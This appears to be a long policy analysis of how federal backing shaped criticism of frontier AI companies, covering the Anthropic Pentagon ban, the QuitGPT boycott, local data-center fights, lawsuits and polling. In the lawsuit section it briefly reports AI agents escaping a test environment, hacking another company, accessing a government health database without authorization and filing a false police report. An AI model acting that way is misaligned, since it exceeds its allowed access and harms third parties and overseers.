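Abandoning the AI industry would hurt Trump. The Associated Press notes that spending on data centers has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and he has taken credit for much of it. Abandoning one company would do him far less harm, because its rivals can take over most of the work. When GSA dropped Claude, agencies could still order ChatGPT or Gemini for almost nothing. Having several cheap suppliers helps protect the government from lock-in, but it also makes each supplier easier to punish.

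A company can rely on the government's general enthusiasm for AI while it lasts, but it has to keep earning support for itself. OpenAI's appearance at the Stargate launch gave it no lasting claim on the White House. A loan guarantee would have, which is one reason to be glad that Sacks refused one.

### Speaking about risk when approval can end

A company that can lose federal approval has a reason to avoid annoying the officials who grant it. The appeals court's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic had publicized its dispute, and Lin concluded that officials punished it for being a critic.

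The frontier AI companies have continued to speak publicly about AI safety, however. In June 2026, three months after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI published a policy paper that departed from the White House's position on AI safety (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Amodei told reporters at the White House on the day of the accord that AI "has very real risks". Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked IPO prospectus, though that took less courage, because securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors.

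Anthropic may also be a poor guide to what other companies would do. Caution is part of its brand, so backing down would have hurt it with its own staff and customers. It could also afford the dispute. Basu reports that it was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A small company that gets half its revenue from the military would have had much more to lose by refusing on grounds of conscience. If it kept its concerns to itself, nobody outside the company would know.

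General warnings also seem safer than specific refusals. Amodei had been warning about AI for years while the Pentagon bought his product, and the ban came only after he rejected a contract term and said so publicly. A company that learns from this might keep warning about AI's risks to humanity but hesitate to tell a department that it can't use a model in a particular way. That would be bad, because the supplier often knows best what its model can't safely do.

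The FTC's inquiry could push companies to be more candid about risks. The agency is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that assures customers its model is safe is easier to charge with deception than one that admits the dangers. The effect will depend on whether the FTC pursues companies that give false reassurance or just those that report the most incidents.

For now, Anthropic's case is the best guide to how a public refusal can hurt a company. Anthropic was off GSA's list for about a month and was still fighting the Pentagon in court eight months after the ban.

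## How have critics answered?

Critics outside the companies have no federal contract to lose, so they can be blunter than a supplier that fears being treated as Anthropic was. Since January 2025 they have responded to the companies' government backing in five main ways: calling it favoritism, arguing that AI safety is patriotic, taking the dispute to towns and states, using OpenAI's tie to Trump against the company, and going to court.

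### Calling it favoritism

On January 17, 2025, four days before the Stargate launch, Warren and another Democratic senator, Michael Bennet, wrote to the heads of seven technology companies, including OpenAI, about million-dollar gifts to Trump's inaugural fund. According to *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (Senator Warren's office, 2025), the senators thought the companies were trying to "curry favor and skirt the rules".

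Altman himself made public the senators' letter about his $1 million donation. He replied on X that the money was his own, and that nobody had sent him such a letter when he gave to Democrats. An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman believed Trump would lead the country through "a pivotal moment for AI and American innovation", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025).

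The gift doesn't explain the Stargate launch very well, although Altman's appearance at the White House the following week must have made the senators' suspicion look well founded. Six other companies had received the same letter, and none of their chief executives stood beside Trump that day. Altman had a $500 billion plan to announce, which probably mattered more. The gifts may still have bought something less specific, such as protection from being the only large company that gave nothing.

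In her November 2025 letter about a federal backstop, Warren compared OpenAI's finances to earlier cases in which companies made risky bets and then demanded a bailout, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). In January 2026 she wrote to Altman that OpenAI seemed to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public bear the cost of failure, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

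Senator Warren and Representative Dave Min led lawmakers in writing to seven corporations that had reportedly given money for Trump's new White House ballroom. The letters warned that a gift meant to influence government decisions could violate bribery law, as Warren's office reported in *Warren, Min, Lawmakers Question Giant Corporations On Trump Ballroom Donations* (2025). Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that received letters, but OpenAI was not.

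Outside Congress, Public Citizen led the letters against Grok. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, helped organize the "People's AI Action Plan" as a rival to Trump's AI Action Plan. More than 90 groups backed it in July 2025, arguing that the industry was writing the government's policy. The White House published Trump's plan the next day.

The criticism has had little visible effect on policy. Altman and Sacks both ruled out a bailout, but they did so before Warren's November letter. The senators were also in the minority in 2025, so companies and officials, including Sacks, could ignore their letters with little consequence. Democrats won back Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 the same senators can chair committees and issue subpoenas, which would make their letters much harder to ignore.

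The favoritism charge is of limited use to safety critics. If official praise tends to follow gifts, outsiders can learn little from the praise about how responsible the company is. But proving that OpenAI got special treatment would not show that its models are dangerous, and a company that won its favors honestly could still be reckless. Altman's joke about his gifts to Democrats shows how easily a company can dismiss the charge as party politics when nearly everyone making it belongs to one party.

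### Claiming patriotism for safety

Some critics accept that the United States should lead China in AI, and argue that safety rules would help it do so. They consider testing models before release a defense measure, because a model could help someone plan an attack on Americans. They also argue that good security matters for defense, because the quickest way for a rival to catch up is to steal a finished model.

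Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company is eight months ahead and that a theft would wipe out its lead. If the chance of a theft is 30%, its expected lead is 5.6 months. Spending a month on better security would shorten the lead to seven months. If that work cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead is still 5.6 months, and any larger reduction leaves the company further ahead than if it had skipped the work. In that case, a rule requiring the work would help the company in the race even while slowing it down.

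Republicans can make this case with little fear of being called soft on China. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. Their bill would require developers to submit the most advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy, which already maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Testers would look for ways a model could escape human control or an adversary could turn it into a weapon. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

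Steve Bannon, who was chief strategist in Trump's first term, goes further and turns the charge of disloyalty on technology billionaires, who he has long argued are loyal to their companies and not to the country. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Other signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Rice are political opponents, so few people would believe they were conspiring to help China.

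This coalition won its clearest victory before any of those proposals appeared. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, originally proposed to last ten years. Hawley and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the moratorium, and Bannon campaigned against it on his show. Senators had many reasons for their votes, including child safety, artists' rights and the powers of their own states, so the result doesn't show that 99 of them were worried about AI taking over. But the moratorium's supporters had made heavy use of the China-race argument and still lost badly in a Republican Senate.

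The White House kept opposing state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress hasn't passed the testing rules that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted. In a November 2026 Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) wrote that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology, though the Democratic takeover might change that.

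The patriotic argument has helped critics stop the administration more than it has helped them pass new rules. It may also have given those who make it some personal protection. In September 2026 the Pentagon and Trump's outside adviser attacked effective altruists and Amodei for putting ideology or foreigners before the nation, an accusation that would sound absurd if aimed at Hawley or Bannon.

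The argument that testing helps America win also gives critics little support for tests that don't. It easily justifies checking whether a model will give a foreign agent instructions for a weapon. But checking whether the model encourages lonely teenagers to hurt themselves has nothing to do with China, and neither does a long pause to study a model that nobody understands. A critic who has always appealed to the race with China may find it awkward to ask for either.

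### Taking the dispute to towns and states

Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, describes how Saline Township, a farming community, got Michigan's Stargate site. Residents discovered that their township board could ignore the president's opinion of Sam Altman but had to follow zoning law.

In late summer 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, Michigan, to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The planning commission rejected the plan, and in September the township board did too, 4 to 1. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued. They argued that the township had no industrial land and so had shut out a legitimate kind of business, which Michigan law calls exclusionary zoning.

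The township settled within weeks. Kelly Marion, the one board member who had voted yes, said that losing in court could have cost homeowners tens of thousands of dollars in tax assessments. The settlement gave the township about $14 million, more than ten times its annual budget but less than 0.1% of the $16 billion project. It also limited noise, water use and future expansion. On October 30, seven weeks after the lawsuit, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site would be part of Stargate, and construction started in November.

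The companies defended the project as good for Michigan and for the nation. OpenAI said AI infrastructure offered "a real chance to reindustrialize the country", according to Michigan Public's *Massive data center project announced for Michigan* (2025). A Related Digital spokesperson told Goldman that there was a "clear national imperative to keep us competitive". A photograph published by Michigan Public (2026) shows the company's banners at the site, which read "Real local benefits", "Low water-use by design" and "Paying our own way on energy".

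Kathryn Haushalter, one of the project's most determined opponents, lives across the road from it. She is a former Marine who served in Afghanistan, which makes her hard to portray as unpatriotic. She tried to join the developer's lawsuit to challenge the settlement, arguing that the board had not approved it properly in public. In February 2026 a county judge turned her down, partly because she had asked too late and the deal was already under way. Related Digital's spokesperson complained to Goldman about "misinformation" concerning water and noise, a milder accusation than O'Leary made against his opponents in Utah.

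Residents still faced powerful supporters of the project outside Washington. OpenAI told Goldman that the office of Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, had contacted the company in February 2025, soon after Trump announced Stargate. Whitmer met Altman by video that spring. The White House launch seems to have helped OpenAI in Michigan, regardless of whether people admired Trump, by showing governors of both parties that somebody was about to spend a great deal of money.

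The electric utility DTE says the Saline Township data center will not raise existing customers' rates, but Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argues that DTE's heavily redacted contracts don't prove this, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). The site is expected to draw power equal to about a quarter of DTE's current peak demand. After the township approved a property tax break, a resident and her lawyer asked the State Tax Commission to intervene, claiming that officials had skipped required steps (Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026)).

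In May 2026 the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in tears over death threats, as 404 Media reported in *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. The board she served on had voted against the data center.

Other Michigan communities learned from the Saline residents' loss. According to Tom's Hardware, at least 19 municipalities in the state have since paused new data centers, and state legislators from both parties have proposed restrictions. A moratorium gives a town time to rewrite its zoning before a developer arrives, which Saline never had. In October 2026, officials in Delhi Township, south of Lansing, told developers to "cease all efforts" days after they said they were exploring a site (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*).

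These local powers have limits. In August, town leaders elsewhere in Michigan still said they could not keep data centers out, and residents had trouble getting recalls of officials onto the ballot (Figueroa Nogueira (2026), *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*). In Ohio, the state supreme court blocked a ballot measure to restrict data centers in Wilmington (Shakur (2026), *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). The measure's supporters said they would try again.

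Ypsilanti Township, in the same county as Saline, offers the best test of whether national purpose sways local voters. The University of Michigan wants to build a data center there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would use it partly for simulations that help the country build nuclear weapons. Few data centers could have a stronger claim to serve national security. Residents overwhelmingly opposed it, and in June 2026 the township board vowed to fight it with everything it had, 404 Media reported. The project's national purpose did not persuade most residents, though some may have objected to the weapons as well as the building, so this isn't a clean test.

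Very little of this criticism was about AI safety. Saline's planning commission worried about farmland, industrial noise and the load on emergency services. Haushalter worries about her well, her electricity bill and her children breathing fumes from diesel generators. Most of these objections would apply equally to a data center used only for weather forecasting. A lawyer for the landowners blamed some of the resistance on general anti-AI feeling. He may be partly right, but he had an interest in making the objections look less specific.

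State governments have also passed laws about the models themselves. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. These duties are modest, but Congress imposed nothing similar. Trump's order against state AI laws suggests that he took them more seriously than a critical letter from a senator.

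### Turning the tie to Trump against OpenAI

In early 2026, public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. A loose group of activists responded by starting QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT. The organizers also cited OpenAI's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

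The Brockmans gave their own money in September 2025, after both the Stargate launch and the one-dollar deal, so the gift could not have paid for either. Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not given to committees like the one that received the gift, and that the couple gave another $25 million to a network that supports candidates friendly to AI. Many customers understandably didn't care that the gift was personal, since Brockman helps run the company.

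The organizers also objected to the use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. The campaign's website, as quoted by Futurism, also blamed ChatGPT for mental health crises and said that employees had quit over "lies, deception and recklessness" by OpenAI's leaders. That last complaint is close to safety criticism, but it came well down the list. QuitGPT said it wanted to make "CEOs think twice before they get in bed with Trump", and it chose ChatGPT partly because the product's users "skew young and progressive".

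The boycott grew much faster after February 27, when Trump banned Anthropic and OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon in its place. By the following week the organizers claimed 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The organizers counted anyone who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared a post about it. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

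Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that measures the use of apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published its estimates:

| Measure | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT | February 28 | +295% from the day before |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | February 28 | +775% from the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT | February 28 | −13% from the day before |
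| US daily users of ChatGPT | Around March 1 | −2% from the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT | March 2 | +3% from the day before |
| US downloads of Claude | February 28 | +51% from the day before |

The rise in uninstalls is real and unusual, but its size is easy to misread. If one user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on a normal day (an invented figure), a 295% increase would raise that to about four. The 13% fall in daily users also looks worse than it was, because February 28 was a Saturday, when fewer people work or study. Compared with the previous week, the drop was only 2%.

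Anthropic gained proportionally more than OpenAI lost. Claude topped Apple's US app chart that Saturday (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*), and by Monday it was the most downloaded app in the country on all phones, according to The Inquirer (2026). But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

Sensor Tower's figures end on March 3, so they can't show how many people came back. People also often leave AI services for reasons unrelated to politics. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a study of card payments that found the four main providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, and that switching jumps when a company releases an important new model. To show a lasting effect, the organizers would need to find more departures than this normal turnover produces.

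Altman responded to the anger by saying that OpenAI had built "technical safeguards" into the Pentagon contract. One of the campaign's organizers said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview in Psst.org's newsletter, that Altman had since told employees he had handled the deal badly. By the time of the interview, the campaign claimed over four million participants, a figure Psst.org had not verified. The campaign was still active in June, when it criticized OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public in a statement (Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

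The boycott is the clearest case of a company losing customers because of government backing. An executive watching it would learn that signing a Pentagon contract hours after a rival refused one on principle can make people angry, but not that they should test their models more carefully. Most of the people who switched also went to another frontier AI company, whose chief executive says the company's own technology might end in disaster.

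The boycott is also the most partisan of the five strategies. Townhall, a conservative outlet, fairly described it as an attempt to make OpenAI rethink its relationship with Trump. The actor Mark Ruffalo promoted it by warning that ChatGPT's president was "Trump's biggest donor". A Republican who fears superintelligence would have little reason to join, and might reasonably conclude that the campaign was against people like him.

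### Going to court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, from developing more advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, is the lead lawyer for the plaintiffs, which are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) says the companies' systems "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", both of which are national security threats.

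The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) build much of their case from the defendants' own warnings about AI, and they agree that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Musk on "civilization destruction", and they cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper and a statement by Zuckerberg about keeping control of superintelligence.

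This makes the usual replies awkward. Trump can call such fears a hoax, but if OpenAI's lawyers did the same, they would have to explain why their own chief executive has voiced them. The companies would also find it hard to accuse the plaintiffs of helping China, because the plaintiffs are repeating what Amodei says on television.

The quotations vary in strength. Altman's date from 2015, before OpenAI had built anything, and he may have been half joking, since he followed one of them with a line about the great companies people would create in the meantime. Amodei's 25% covers many bad outcomes besides extinction. The most useful admission is in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, where the company wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Companies can be penalized for false statements in such filings, but they also have an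 incentive to list every risk they can imagine, because they must disclose serious ones.

Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. No statute forbids companies from building superintelligence. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the public at large, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence at all.

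A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, as Swenson explains. A 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer supports this argument, because California's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as an injury.

The harder problem for the plaintiffs is that the worst of the harm hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were skeptical that anyone could sue over an AI catastrophe in advance. The plaintiffs try to get around this by citing incidents that have already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked another company. Later incidents included unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge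 could take these incidents seriously and still order something much narrower than a freeze, such as better controls on agents.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately reply. A day after the suit was filed, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Some of the same companies are also being sued for the opposite reason. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a complaint that they broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

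State governments are better placed than nonprofits to sue, because enforcing state law is their job. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Claims Journal, they want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values.

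OpenAI's reply to Florida was the most substantial response any of these critics received. A spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". By September OpenAI was also dealing with the hacking incidents and its own chief executive's calls for a slowdown, and either could explain the pause. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

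### Which strategies answer the charge of disloyalty?

| Strategy | Main complaint | Answer to the charge of disloyalty | Main supporters | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Money and access | Indirect: the companies serve themselves | Mostly Democrats | Denials on the record |
| Patriotism for safety | Weapons, theft, loss of control | Direct: safety protects the country | Both parties | The 99–1 Senate vote |
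| Towns and states | Power, water and land, but safety in some state laws | Mostly avoids it | Both parties | Local moratoriums and SB 53 |
| Boycott | Ties to Trump, ICE and the Pentagon | None: it opposes the government openly | Mostly the left | A few days of heavy uninstalls |
| Lawsuits | Safety and harm to users | Avoids it by quoting the companies | Nonprofits and states | No ruling yet |

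Only Hawley, Bannon and their allies answer the accusation directly, and they can do so partly because of who they are. A Democrat or an effective altruist could make the same argument about stolen models and persuade fewer Republicans. That is unfair, but it suggests that safety groups gain more from recruiting conservative speakers than from improving their own patriotic language.

Avoiding the charge of being unpatriotic can work just as well as answering it. A judge can decide whether Anthropic created a public nuisance without considering whether Public Citizen is patriotic. A lawsuit is also harder to ignore than a letter, because a defendant who doesn't respond can lose. OMB didn't answer Public Citizen's first two letters about Grok, but the companies Public Citizen has sued will have to file a reply.

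The boycott and the favoritism letters carry the greatest risk of making safety a partisan cause. Their organizers might reasonably reply that they never set out to protect a bipartisan safety movement, and that a company which takes sides in politics should expect its opponents to respond. The risk matters most to people who care mainly about safety, because a federal testing law will usually need votes from both parties in the Senate. If voters see worry about AI as another way of disliking Trump, Republican senators will find it much easier to vote no. Nobody has measured whether this has happened, but Florida's lawsuit is some evidence that it hasn't yet.

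The local campaigns carry a different risk, that people will mistake them for campaigns for AI safety. They have broad support and have stopped or delayed more construction than any safety argument has. But OpenAI could meet most of what Saline's residents asked for by building its own power plant, recycling its cooling water and paying for the fire department, and still train the same model there.

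## Has the endorsement protected the companies from criticism?

Public opinion has moved toward the critics since the Stargate launch. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025, three months after the launch, that Americans had "mixed feelings" about how AI was affecting society. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked again the following March, people were gloomier, and 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, attitudes toward AI also cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

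So the endorsement didn't stop public opinion of AI from getting worse. It may still have slowed the decline, or protected the companies with some audiences and not others.

### How worried the public is

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

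Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another national poll of adults, released on September 30, in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably choose "somewhat concerned", so the combined 73% doesn't show that most people think extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

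The same Quinnipiac poll also measured trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is closer to a measure of legitimacy. Only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in them and 21% had some, while 45% had none. Any standing Altman gained by appearing with the president has not made the public trust AI company leaders.

Both September polls came soon after the hacking incidents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, when people may have been unusually anxious. But 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so much of the pessimism predated those events.

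Opposition to data centers has risen faster. From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." According to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% were opposed, 48% of them strongly, and 27% were in favor. (The 48% is a share of everyone, so about two-thirds of the opponents felt strongly.)

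Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found only 49% of 1,330 people opposed in about the same weeks, but it offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose. Among people who took a side, opposition was similar in the two polls, at 70% in Annenberg's and 72% in Gallup's. A lot of the opposition in Gallup's poll may therefore have come from people without strong views, who could still have been persuaded.

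They seem to have joined the opponents. When Annenberg asked 1,320 adult citizens again between June 16 and July 19, opposition to local data centers had risen to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

### When pollsters mention China

When pollsters directly present the race with China as a reason to develop AI faster, more people usually reject the argument than accept it, even though this is where it should do best.

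A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken December 12–15, 2025, offered a choice between developing AI carefully to manage risks to the United States and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. That wording makes caution easy to choose because it doesn't mention a downside. Change Research, a polling company, included one when it asked 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if that could mean giving up the American lead to China. A majority still did, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though that question didn't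 mention China.

Voters do care about competition with China. In an earlier March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, majorities supported keeping the American lead and slowing Chinese development. But when voters had to choose between safety and competing with China, most chose safety.

Most people also don't share the officials' view of the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, in which 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Only 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Criticism is hard to present as a threat to the American lead when most people don't believe there is one or don't care much about it.

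Still, some polls suggest that the argument has gained ground among Republicans. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll in which 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over being first to get extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, ran the poll and described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which hardly anyone would oppose. By December 2025, Fox News found Republicans more willing than Democrats to move ahead with AI. Change Research reported majority support for stricter rules in every party in March 2025, but in April 2026 it said only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, and even in the poll least favorable to the critics, more Republicans sided with them than against them.

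### How the parties differ

If Trump's endorsement protects AI companies anywhere, it should be among Republicans, who are more likely to trust him.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Oppose a data center in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 57% | 38% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
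| Prefer care to being first | TIME, June 2024 | 75% | 75% |

Republicans are clearly less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI. The gap in AP-NORC (2026) is 22 points, too large to be due to chance when the margins of error are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. Chance could explain why the Republican figure is above half. Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar gap in a January 2026 survey, in which 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment.

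Changes in opinion over time are better evidence of Trump's influence than a gap between the parties, which he may not have caused. The most striking change is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

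Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI news, but only liberals became more worried. We would expect roughly this pattern if the endorsement reassured Trump's supporters. If conservatives' concern would otherwise have risen as much as liberals' did, something held it down by about 20 points.

But that assumption is very uncertain. Liberals may have become more worried because Trump was backing the companies, in which case his support hurt the companies among liberals and did little to help them among conservatives. People also tend to worry more about national problems when the other party is in power, and in 2023 the president was a Democrat. YouGov compared only 2023 with 2026, so the gap could have opened before Stargate.

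Data centers don't fit as well with the idea that Trump protects the companies among his own voters. He launched Stargate, a program to build data centers, yet Republican opposition to having one nearby rose from 38% in Annenberg's spring survey to a majority by the summer. As in Saline Township, this opposition is seldom about dangerous models, and people who admire Trump can still object to a gas plant near their homes. But it does show that his enthusiasm for a project wasn't enough to keep his voters in favor of it.

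His enthusiasm may not carry much weight outside his party either, and may even count against the companies, because many voters distrust his administration on AI. In a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters for Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 39% did not trust the Trump administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Another 16% did not trust it much, and 15% trusted it a great deal (Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026)).

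### What experiments on wording and cues suggest

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect because the researcher decides what people hear. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked voters about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then repeated the question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while half the voters still preferred limits.

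The rise is probably larger than a real campaign could achieve. The poll seems to have had no comparison group that answered twice without the prompt, so some people may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollster was looking for. The pollster also reminded them of China seconds before asking, whereas in ordinary life people hear about China and about a rogue AI agent on different days. The result suggests that the China-race argument can sway some people who haven't thought about it, but the poll didn't test an endorsement of any company.

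Research on other subjects provides good evidence that a president's cues can change opinion. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. A comparison group heard nothing about his views. Many Republicans moved in whichever direction they heard Trump favored, especially those who knew less about politics. Most people know little about AI policy, so a president's cue could work well there too. But people who follow Trump on a policy may still believe a former employee who says that OpenAI cut its safety tests short.

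Wording can also lower opposition without any appeal to China or to Trump. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 10 and 11. In that survey, 57% wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was a data center with no rules on its AI, but 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements and other guardrails. If that is right, companies might win over more people by accepting rules than by appearing with the president.

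The survey's 19-point drop is large enough that some of it is probably real, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size. The institute campaigns for regulation and recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. It also found that older voters were much more concerned about AI than younger ones (73% of those 65 and over, against 41% of those under 35), while AP-NORC, which samples people at random, found more concern among the young.

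### What lawmakers have done

A company can tolerate public disapproval if lawmakers don't act against it. So far, Congress has given neither the AI companies nor their critics what they wanted.

The White House and its allies in the industry wanted a federal law to override state AI rules. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium in July 2025, Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but it can't repeal them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

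President Trump's endorsement did not deter California, the companies' home state, from regulating them, and the state went further afterward than it had before. In September 2024, four months before the Stargate launch, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a fairly strict AI safety bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, probably mainly because it was milder. As a Democrat with national ambitions, he also had little to lose by annoying Trump.

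The critics wanted binding federal rules for frontier models and don't have them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, both Democrats, are behind two of them. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer.

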